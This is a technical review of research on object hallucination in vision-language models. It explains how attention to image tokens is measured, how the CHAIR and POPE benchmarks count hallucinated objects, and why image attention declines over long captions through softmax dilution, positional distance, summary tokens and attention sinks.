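# Attention to image tokens as a signal of object hallucination in vision-language models

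## What is attention to image tokens, and how are hallucinated objects counted?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. When a user asks it to describe a photograph, it sometimes mentions an object that the photograph does not contain, such as a fork beside a plate that has none. Researchers call this object hallucination. Since 2023, several groups have tried to detect it by measuring how much weight the model's attention mechanism puts on the image as the model produces each word.

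Current models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models were perception errors, and a fifth of all the failures involved misidentifying an object, person or role. One item in *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a head facing the viewer with the eyes looking left. GPT-6-Astra and three other models each answered in all three attempts that the gaze was toward the observer.

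Those figures are shares of mistakes on tests designed to provoke them, so they don't measure how often mistakes occur in ordinary captions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six open models describe 5,000 photographs in detail. Between 15% (Gemma-4-E4B) and 26% (InstructBLIP-7B) of the distinct objects named in the captions counted as hallucinated. All six models are small, and the largest commercial models may well hallucinate less.

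### From picture to caption

A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector then converts those vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much of this research, has a small neural network as its connector and produces 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. MiniGPT-4's connector compresses the picture into 32 tokens, as *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes in its comparison of the two designs. In other models, including Qwen3-VL, the number varies with the size of the image.

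The language model receives a single sequence, usually the image tokens followed by the user's prompt. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the sequence. The 80th token of a LLaVA caption therefore depends on 576 image tokens, the prompt and the 79 tokens the model has already written.

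Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search keeps several partial captions and returns the one with the best overall score. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) modifies beam search to reduce hallucination. The choice of decoding method matters when comparing error rates. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that a beam of five gave fewer hallucinated objects than smaller beams in captioning models with the standard training objective. But in one model with a different objective, 12.2% of captions contained a hallucinated object with a beam of five, compared with 10.8% with a beam of one.

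### Attention weights

Inside the language model, a stack of layers updates a vector for every token in the sequence, the token's hidden state. Attention is the step at which one token's vector takes in information from others. For the token at position *i* the layer computes a query vector, and for each token *j* up to and including *i* a key vector. The attention weight that *i* puts on *j* is

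$$\omega_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D}\right)}$$

where *D* is the length of the vectors. The better query and key match, the larger the numerator. The denominator adds up the same quantity over every token that *i* may attend to, and for that reason the weights of one token always sum to 1. The layer then takes a third vector from each token, its value vector, multiplies it by the weight, and adds the results together. Attention is thus a fixed budget, and whatever goes to text does not go to the picture.

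Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in separate heads that have their own queries, keys and values. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token has 1,024 sets of attention weights, and each set sums to 1. To give a word a single attention score, researchers must choose which heads and layers to combine.

Image attention is the part of the budget that goes to the picture. For one head *h* in layer *ℓ*, with *n* image tokens, it is

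$$\text{image attention}^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \omega^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}$$

Jiang and colleagues call this the visual attention ratio. In their notation, *i* is the last position in the sequence when the model predicts the word, so the image attention of "bench" is measured at the step that outputs "bench".

A toy case has three image tokens and three text tokens. Each score is the scaled product of a query and a key, before exponentiation.

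| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.467 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.172 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.063 |
| Text 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.172 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.063 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.063 |

Image attention is 0.467 + 0.172 + 0.063, or about 0.70. Suppose the score of the last text token rises from 0 to 3 and nothing else changes. Its exponential becomes 20.1, the total more than doubles, and image attention drops to 0.32, even though the query matches the three image tokens as well as before. Low image attention can therefore mean that the image tokens have low scores or that some text token has a high one.

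To get one number per word, researchers combine attention weights across heads and layers. The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), for example, averages image attention over all heads and adds it up over a range of middle layers, so it can be larger than 1. However the weights are combined, they measure how much of each token's value vector enters the weighted sum, not what the vector contains. Text tokens late in the sequence have already absorbed some image information in earlier layers, so a word with low image attention may still draw on the image through them.

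The logit lens lets researchers read some of the information in a token's hidden state. Normally, the model's output layer converts only the final layer's hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary. With the logit lens, a researcher multiplies a hidden state from any layer by the same output matrix, applies the softmax, and reads off the most probable word. Jiang and colleagues applied this method to image tokens. If the top word at a patch in the middle of a bus is "bus", the token carries that meaning in a form the output layer can decode. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found such matching words mainly in layers 19 to 26. An unrelated word at an earlier layer does not prove that the information is missing, since it may be in a form the output matrix does not decode.

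### Which objects count as hallucinated

Most of the research uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects of 80 types, and a score named CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map them onto the 80 types, so that "player" becomes "person". It takes care that "hot dog" does not yield a dog. Then it compares the result with the objects known to be in the image. There are two versions:

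$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One model's caption reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." It mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, so CHAIR_I is 1/3 and CHAIR_S is 1. A second model's caption mentions only the person and the cell phone and scores 0 on both. Across the two captions, CHAIR_I is 1/5 because one of the five objects mentioned is hallucinated, and CHAIR_S is 1/2 because one of the two captions contains a hallucination.

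CHAIR_S depends heavily on caption length. If each object in a caption had an independent 10% chance of being absent from the image, 27% of captions with three objects would contain an error, and 65% of captions with ten. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The average length of mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 36 words to 99, and its CHAIR_S rose from 25% to 77%. Its CHAIR_I doubled from 15% to 30%, so a larger share of the objects it mentioned were also absent from the image. A method that makes a model write less will therefore appear to reduce hallucination unless researchers check caption length. Researchers now mostly ask for a detailed description and allow up to 512 tokens, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026),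 which still uses the 2018 formulas.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the matching and the annotations. Chen and colleagues list cases in which the matching fails. If a caption says that an empty park would be a good place for people to spend an afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as hallucinated. It also matches the colour orange to the fruit. This error was so frequent in the captions of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B that Chen and colleagues excluded the word from their main results, although including it did not change their conclusions. CHAIR also misses real errors. If a photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts "person" as correct. It does not count invented objects outside the 80 types.

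Gaps in the annotations instead raise the hallucination count, because a correct mention of an unlabelled chair is counted as a hallucination. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing object detectors, traces many of the most confident detector errors on COCO to faulty annotations, some of which left objects unmarked. Rohrbach and colleagues reduced the problem by accepting an object if either the outlines or the human-written captions of the image include it. For instance, people call a coffee table a "table", while the COCO label is "dining table". Using only one of the two sources made the measured rate too high.

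Li and colleagues proposed a test that avoids captions altogether. POPE asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?", six for each of 500 COCO images, half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three draws:

- at random (the random setting);
- from the commonest objects in the dataset (popular);
- from those that most often appear together with what is in the picture (adversarial).

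InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 89% on random questions to 81% on popular and 74% on adversarial ones.

POPE's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 can make a model that always answers "yes" look better than it is. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" almost every time, which gave it 50% accuracy and an F1 of 67. Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR under rewording, because LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four versions of the question. But LLaVA at the time answered "yes" to at least 95% of their questions. A model that does so will have an F1 near 67 however the question is worded, so the result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

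POPE has also become easy. *RePOPE* (2025), which relabelled the benchmark, found that many models answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly. It also found that correcting the annotation errors, most of which were in questions whose official answer was "yes", changes the ranking of the models. POPE is of limited use for studying how attention changes as a text gets longer, because its answers are only one word long. Nearly all of that work relies on CHAIR labels.

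### Scoring a detector

A hallucination detector scores each object word and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the user. Two measures summarise performance over all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of hallucinated objects flagged against the share of real objects flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly drawn real one, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated and recall is the share of hallucinated objects that are flagged. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of all objects that are hallucinated.

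Suppose a detector ranks five objects from most to least suspicious, and they are real, hallucinated, hallucinated, real, and real. The hallucinated object ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs of one hallucinated and one real object, so AUROC is 0.67. Precision is 1/2 at the first hallucinated object and 2/3 at the second. Their average, a common way to compute AUPRC, is 0.58, compared with 0.40 for guessing.

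AUPRC figures from different papers are often not comparable because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Chen and colleagues treat hallucinated objects as the positive class, and random guessing scores 0.25 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jiang and colleagues treat real objects as the positive class. Their data for the same model contain 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words, so random guessing scores 0.70. AUROC stays the same if one swaps the classes and reverses the score, so it does not have this problem.

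### Guessing from language

Interest in image attention comes from the intuition that a model that names an object without attending to the image is relying on language habits. Rohrbach and colleagues found early evidence for the role of language habits. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of food, a captioning model wrote "broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model had predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". In a controlled comparison of variants of one captioning model, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's. Five years later, Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects that four vision-language models hallucinated were among the ten most common in COCO.

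Chen and colleagues directly check whether the model needed the picture to produce an individual word. They give the model its own caption together with a blank grey image. If it still predicts the same hallucinated object, it did not need the picture for that word.

The "without looking" part is much less certain. It assumes that image attention measures whether the model uses the picture, but a model can attend to a dark coat on a chair and still call it a cat. An early experiment by Rohrbach and colleagues also gave some reason for caution. They replaced a captioning model's attention over separate image regions with a plain average of those regions, and CHAIR_S rose from 10.8% to 14.2%. When they also replaced the regions with a single summary of the whole image, it rose to 25.7%. Most of the increase therefore came from losing the detailed visual input rather than the ability to weight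 it, although attention worked differently in that older design, so the numbers do not apply to present-day models.

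## Does attention to the image fall as a caption grows, and why?

Image attention falls substantially as a caption grows. In *IKOD*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had eight open models describe 500 COCO photographs. They averaged image attention over all layers and heads at every step, divided each caption into 20 equal parts, and compared the first part with the last. In seven of the models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, image attention dropped by between 53% (InternVL3-8B) and 80% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B). It dropped by only 26% in InstructBLIP-7B, whose connector compresses the picture into 32 tokens.

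In LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, more than 91% of attention heads put less weight on the image in the last fifth of the caption than in the first, so a few unusual heads do not explain the fall. Longer captions do not always come with a larger drop. Qwen3-VL wrote the longest captions, at 324 words on average, but attention to the image fell more in LLaVA-OneVision, whose captions averaged 214 words.

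The curve starts differently in long chains of reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested eight recent models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on visual puzzles and mathematics problems. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own earlier words kept rising. Image attention showed the same decline even when counting only the highest value across all heads and layers at each step.

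They also tested whether the models still needed the picture after the peak. At a chosen step they deleted all the image tokens from the model's memory and let it finish the answer from the text alone. Some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
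| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B, LogicVista | 55.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-VL-32B lost almost half its accuracy when the image was deleted after 50 tokens, so it was still using the image at that point. Accuracy recovered when the deletion came at step 200, which Sammani and Deligiannis take as a sign that the models need the image much less by then. That is probably true in part, but many answers had already ended. On HallusionBench, deletion at step 200 saved at most 4.8% of the prompt on average, which suggests that few answers were still being generated.

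### Dilution by text

The simplest explanation for the decline is arithmetic: the number of image tokens stays fixed, while every new word adds a term to the denominator of the softmax. Suppose each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens has an exponentiated score of 1 and each text token has one of 4.48, which corresponds to a raw score 1.5 higher. With *t* text tokens,

$$\text{image attention}(t) = \frac{576}{576 + 4.48\,t}$$

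After 50 text tokens, the image tokens receive 576/800, or 72%, of the attention. After 240, they receive 35%, though no image token's score has fallen. Their share is 11% at 1,000 text tokens and 6% at 2,000, so once the text is long, doubling its length roughly halves the share of attention on the image.

The numbers in the example above are invented, and real shares can be far lower. In *Persistent Visual Memory*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B as it described COCO pictures in enough detail to guide a painter who could not see them. In layers 8 to 27 of the model's 36, image attention began above 10% and fell to almost nothing as the description grew. In the first eight layers, it stayed below 5% throughout.

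Huang, Qu and colleagues also turn the arithmetic into a theorem. Let there be *M* image tokens, none with a score above *s*<sub>max</sub>, and let the exponentiated scores of the text tokens average at least *μ*. Then

$$\text{image attention}(t) \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}, \qquad \beta = M e^{s_{\max}}$$

For large *t* the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any decline within an ordinary caption. The constant *β* is calculated as if every image token had the highest possible score, which can make *β* so large that the bound stays close to 1 for hundreds of words.

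The measured curve for Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence, since image attention followed 1/*t* fairly closely. The ratio of total attention on text to total attention on the image rose linearly at first, then levelled off at nearly 100 to 1. Huang, Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to a limit on how much earlier text the model effectively attends to.

Dilution is certain only if the query stays fixed. Each new word has its own query, which may match the image tokens better than the last one did, so a model could in principle offset dilution whenever it came to a new object. Qwen3-VL does not do this enough to stop the decline in the measured averages, but attention could still recover briefly at particular words.

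### Distance from the picture

Several groups attribute the fall to the way models encode token position. Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle per token is large for some pairs and very small for others. When the model compares a query with a key, the rotation they share cancels, so the attention score depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them.

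In a simplified example, a query and a key match perfectly at distance zero, and three pairs each add 1 to the score. The pairs turn by 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 radians per token, so at any distance each contributes the cosine of the angle it has turned. The score starts at 3 and drops to 1.16 at a distance of 10 tokens and to about −0.01 at 300, but it climbs back to 0.96 at 600. A real attention head has many more pairs, so these swings partly cancel and the score declines more smoothly.

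A growing caption moves each new word one position further from the picture, while the word just before it is always one position away. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) makes this argument with a known bound on the score of a query and a key that are *r* positions apart:

$$|\text{score}(r)| \le C\,\bigl(|S_1| + |S_2| + \dots + |S_{d/2}|\bigr), \qquad S_j = e^{i r\theta_1} + \dots + e^{i r\theta_j}$$

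Here $\theta_j$ is the speed of pair *j*, *d* the length of the vectors, and *C* a constant that depends on their content. Each $S_j$ adds up the rotations of the first *j* pairs, which partly cancel when the pairs point in different directions. The right-hand side tends to shrink with distance. *Beyond Sequential Distance* concludes that the attention mechanism suppresses the image as the answer gets longer, and proposes an encoding that holds the distance between text and image constant. The bound doesn't establish this suppression, because it limits only the magnitude of a score, and a negative score forced towards zero would rise. Trained queries and keys may also produce scores well within the limit, in which case lowering the limit would not change them.

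Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Far and Clearly*, also attribute the fading of image attention to rotary encoding. Their method, FarSight, leaves the encoding unchanged but adds slots to the softmax at the positions of tokens the model has not yet written. These slots absorb some of the attention, which the method then discards. According to the published equation, this shrinks the weights of image and text tokens by the same factor, so the balance between them does not change for a given query. A drop in hallucination under FarSight therefore does not test the distance explanation.

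Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenPenalty*, describe the same decay in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and assume it is exponential in distance. In their comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S falls from 51.0% to 41.6% with FarSight and to 38.0% with their method, TokenTruth. But the formula for TokenTruth subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, which would further reduce attention to the image, while their code listing applies the penalty only to future tokens. TokenTruth also adjusts attention heads in a separate step, so its lower CHAIR_S is weak evidence about the effect of distance.

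The same comparison includes a more relevant model, CCA-LLaVA, a version of LLaVA trained with rearranged positions that bring the image tokens closer to the text. Its CHAIR_S is 43.0%, and it names 80.4% of the objects present, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary model. This suggests that token position affects hallucination, although retraining may have changed other things too.

### Telling dilution from distance

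Dilution lowers the weight of every image token by the same factor, whereas a distance penalty should lower the weight of the farthest tokens most. LLaVA reads the image row by row, so the top left patch is 575 positions further from the caption than the bottom right one. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on discarding redundant image tokens, finds that attention shifts towards the patches nearest the text and attributes the shift to rotary encoding. Dilution alone would not produce that pattern. However, in a model that reads from left to right, the last image tokens have already taken in information from the earlier ones, so they may draw more attention because they contain more information rather than because they are closer to the text.

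*Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It removes some of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and tests two ways of numbering the positions of the rest. Neither restores image attention to its original level. The paper argues that with the original position numbers, the remaining image tokens are still far from the text and so lose attention to nearby text tokens, which have higher scores. Distance and dilution then reinforce each other, since text that scores higher because it is close also dilutes attention to the image faster.

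The IKOD decoding method reduces the amount of competing text by averaging groups of text tokens into single entries. Yang and colleagues prove that this always raises image attention for a fixed query. In the three Qwen models they tested, the query also keeps its original position, so the extra image attention cannot come from a shorter distance to the image. In LLaVA-1.5, averaging also moves the query closer to the image, which mixes the effect of less text with the effect of a shorter distance.

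Dilution follows from how softmax works, and the 1/*t* curve in Qwen3-VL fits it well. The shift within the picture suggests that distance also contributes, but none of these experiments measures how much of the decline it causes. Neither explanation accounts well for InstructBLIP, which uses rotary encoding and wrote slightly longer captions than LLaVA-1.5, yet its image attention fell by only a quarter. How strongly a model's queries match its image tokens must also matter, and neither the number of words nor their distance from the picture determines that.

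### Hallucinated objects come late

Hallucinated objects tend to appear towards the end of a caption, where image attention is low. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) calculated each object's relative position in captions of 500 COCO images by dividing its place in the text by the text's length. This position alone separates hallucinated from real objects with an AUROC of about 0.71 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Yang and colleagues compared mentions within the same caption and found that hallucinated objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than real ones, depending on the model.

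Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TARAC*, examined position and attention together. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, kept only the first mention of each object, and excluded words that the model writes in several tokens. This left 945 words for real objects and 194 for hallucinated ones. The hallucinated words generally came later and had lower image attention.

Including repeated mentions raised the counts to 2,119 real and 256 hallucinated words, and many of the real words now had low image attention as well. Xie and colleagues explain that the model can infer a repeated word from its first mention. For example, once a caption has mentioned a dog, the model can easily predict "dog" in the next sentence from the text.

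*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar association on a random sample of COCO images, mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Average attention to the image fell as the text grew in all the models plotted. Hallucinated tokens clustered late in the text, and hallucination was much more common among the 30% of tokens with the least image attention than among the rest.

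The difference in image attention between hallucinated and real objects is small compared with the overall decline over a caption. In the eight models Yang and colleagues studied, hallucinated mentions had on average only 0.1% to 9.7% less image attention than real ones, while overall image attention fell by more than half in seven of the models. Most words after the opening of a caption have the same low level of image attention, whether they are right or wrong. Low image attention and hallucination could also be associated because both occur late in captions, which a later section examines.

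Xie and colleagues designed TARAC to counter the decline. At each step, in a range of middle layers, it takes the highest weight that any head puts on each image token and blends it with the weights from earlier steps. It then adds a multiple of the result to the current attention of every head and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The next table gives their results on 500 COCO images with and without TARAC. Recall is the share of objects in the image that the caption names.

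| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.4% → 30.0% | 13.4% → 8.1% | 77.5% → 72.0% | 89.1 → 83.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.8% → 13.6% | 7.2% → 5.3% | 69.3% → 57.1% | 102.5 → 63.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 37.2% → 31.6% | 9.3% → 8.8% | 66.3% → 63.5% | 176.0 → 130.9 |

Qwen2-VL's captions became 38% shorter. Hallucinated objects come late in a caption, so one that stops early will contain fewer of them regardless of attention, and part of the improvement is probably due to length alone. The LLaVA-1.5 result is more convincing because its captions shrank by only 7% while the share of hallucinated objects fell by 40%, but the model also named fewer of the objects that were present. Xie and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by its CHAIR results, so those results may overstate the improvement somewhat.

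One hallucination can lead to others, and these follow-up errors would accumulate towards the end of a caption even if attention to the image stayed constant. Tang and colleagues call them snowball hallucinations and give the example of a model that invents a bridge and then describes its handrails. In *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods that adjust LLaVA-1.5's hidden states while it writes made hallucinations less frequent, but that a larger share of the remaining ones were snowball hallucinations.

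### Is length itself to blame?

Zheng and colleagues suspected that hallucinations come late in a caption because the model runs out of things it can recognise. To test this, they reduced how much was left to describe. In one experiment they cropped photographs to a central square of about a third of the original area and labelled the objects again by hand. In another they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinations came earlier in both cases.

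In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of descriptive sentences in the prompt, padding each prompt to four sentences in total to control for length. Hallucinations appeared earlier when the prompt had already described more of the image.

They explain this by two requirements on the text, coherence and completeness. A coherent description has to fit what came before without repeating it, so the model must keep moving on to new parts of the image. A complete description has to reach the expected amount of detail and end naturally. If the model runs out of recognisable objects before the description seems finished, it adds objects that are merely plausible. This happens late in the description of an uncropped photograph, because there is plenty to mention first.

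The image itself seems to lead models to invent particular objects, even when the wording of the prompt changes. Zheng and colleagues gave each image five different prompts and counted how often the same hallucinated object came back. On average, only about 30% of the hallucinations were objects that appeared in just one of the five answers.

They also computed the cosine similarity between the model's attention maps over the image tokens for each pair of objects in a caption. Pairs of hallucinated objects had more similar maps than pairs of real ones. In their examples, a real object's map concentrates on the object, while the maps of hallucinated objects spread over the same scattered patches. They suggest that the conflict between staying consistent and finding something new disperses the model's attention. However, position might explain some of the similarity. Hallucinated objects cluster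 near the end of the caption, so two of them are likely to be close together, and the comparison does not match pairs by distance.

The cropping experiment is harder to reconcile with dilution. LLaVA-1.5 turns a cropped photograph into the same 576 tokens as a full one, and cropping adds no text, so dilution would not make image attention start lower. But this is also the smallest experiment, with 50 images, because the labelling was done by hand. Cropping can also cut objects in half and make them harder to recognise.

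The prompt experiments have a different weakness. Descriptive sentences add text tokens before the caption begins, diluting image attention from the caption's first word. Prompts with the same number of sentences can still differ in token count, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts differed in length. Asking for "other details" may itself encourage the model to describe more than it can recognise. Both kinds of experiment measure relative position, which can also shift because the caption's length changes. The results make it unlikely that word count alone drives hallucination, but attention decay could still be one of several causes. Zheng and colleagues call context one potential factor.

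HalTrapper, a detector based on this explanation, provokes hallucinations in order to recognise them. When a caption is finished, HalTrapper replaces the end marker with "There is also" and lets the model name one more object. That object is probably invented, since the caption has usually covered the real ones. HalTrapper then flags an earlier object as a possible hallucination if its attention map closely resembles that of the extra object. In a separate test, HalTrapper prompts the model to imagine what lies outside the frame in eight directions, and treats an object as more suspect the more often it appears in the answers.

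Comparing attention maps gave an AUROC of 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.77 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.76 for Qwen-VL-Chat, all above the 0.71 from position alone. The imagination test gave 0.81 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.78 for LLaVA-1.5, but only 0.61 for MiniGPT-4. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to MiniGPT-4's limited ability to follow instructions.

HalTrapper runs the model a second time with the names of the suspected objects inserted after the image. This makes those objects more probable in the second run, and the method subtracts part of that run's scores from the original ones. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 52.2% to 41.6% and CHAIR_I from 14.6% to 11.9%, while recall stayed at 80% and the average length at about 100. On AMBER, a benchmark with fuller annotations than COCO, the share of Qwen2-VL's answers containing a hallucination fell from 50.3% to 46.1%. HalTrapper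 does not edit the attention weights, so hallucinated objects can be suppressed without directly boosting attention to the image.

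## What are summary tokens, and do hallucinations follow them?

As a caption grows, its text takes attention away from the image, but some text tokens take far more than others. A full stop, for instance, can draw strong attention from most of the tokens after it. In *OPERA*, Huang and colleagues called such tokens summary tokens and argued that they lead models to hallucinate. Hallucinations often start soon after a summary token, but a large share of all words also come soon after one, because punctuation is so common. Neither of the two papers that counted hallucinations near these tokens compares its count with the number expected by chance.

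### The columnar pattern

In a plot of attention weights, each row stands for a token and each column for an earlier token that it can attend to. If many later tokens attend to the same earlier one, its column shows up as a vertical stripe. Huang and colleagues saw these stripes in plots for captions, often at full stops and quotation marks, and noticed that many hallucinations began just after them. They tested four open models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra.

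They suggest that the model uses the full stop as a summary. In early layers, the full stop collects information from the text before it, and in later layers, the words after it use that information. A single vector cannot hold all the detail of a picture, so the summary loses visual information. As summaries accumulate, the model relies more on them and less on the distant image tokens, and fills the gaps with things that usually appear with what it has already mentioned. If the previous sentence mentioned a road, for example, the model may add cars.

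The columns support only part of this account. Huang and colleagues score a column over recent generated tokens and leave out the image, so a strong column does not show that the image lost attention. The word "road" could also make "cars" likely without any summary token, because later tokens can attend to "road" directly. Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of error to an association between roads and cars that the model learned in training, in which case the full stop would be at most the route by which the association takes effect.

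### Anchors in text models

The idea of a summary token builds on research into text-only models. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT2-XL classifies a text after reading labelled examples, such as one film review marked "Positive" and another marked "Negative". They estimated how much each attention connection mattered by multiplying its weight by the gradient of the loss. In early layers, the most important connections carried information from the reviews to the label words, and in later layers from the label words to the position where the model gives its answer. Wang and colleagues called the label words anchors.

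They tested the first stage by preventing the label words from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's answers substantially, but doing it in the last five had little effect. Isolating randomly chosen other words also had little effect. The evidence for the second stage is weaker because it is correlational. In deep layers, attention to a label word predicted whether the model would choose that label, with an AUROC near 0.8.

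Label words are a special case, since they name the possible answers. Other experiments on text models looked at punctuation directly. *OPERA* does not depend on these experiments, but they are relevant to whether a full stop can hold a summary. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) replaced the hidden states of some tokens with states from another run and measured how much the output changed. When the phrase that expressed a preference came right before the end of the text, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens after the phrase, the ratio was 1.15. The full stops mattered more, relative to the phrase, when the phrase was farther back in the text. Huang and colleagues suppose that something similar happens with the image.

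However, models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set hidden states to zero in three models and checked whether they could still answer questions. GPT-2 still did well when layers 7 to 11 kept almost nothing except the hidden states of full stops and question marks. In DeepSeek, punctuation alone was enough only in the first and last layers. Gemma had no layer in which punctuation was both necessary and sufficient. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting stopwords, articles and commas made models worse at two benchmarks, even when only irrelevant ones were deleted.

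### Attention sinks

A token can also attract attention without summarising anything. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to process very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory. When Llama-2-13B kept the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. With line breaks in place of those first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

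Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the rule that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to some tokens even when it has nothing useful to add. The first tokens can take this spare attention because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues named them attention sinks.

Suppose 100 tokens all have a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head outputs the average of their value vectors whether or not that helps. Adding a token with a score of 7 and a value vector of zero draws 92% of the attention to that token and shrinks the head's output to 8% of its previous size. If some of the 100 tokens are image tokens, their weights shrink by the same factor, even though they were not relevant to what the head computes. Low image attention in such a head therefore does not mean that the model has stopped using the image.

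Experiments with other attention functions support the explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function that does not force the weights to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models must form sinks for one class of tasks, in which the model should do nothing until a trigger appears. Its experiments also replaced softmax with a function without the sum-to-1 constraint, and the sinks disappeared.

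Later papers often treat summary tokens and attention sinks as the same thing. Xie and colleagues, for example, describe *OPERA* as disrupting the attention sink on text tokens. The two look alike in an attention plot, but they differ in the information they pass to later tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention and carries little information. It lists full stops and line breaks among the places where sinks form, but by its definition a full stop that passes on the content of a sentence is not a sink.

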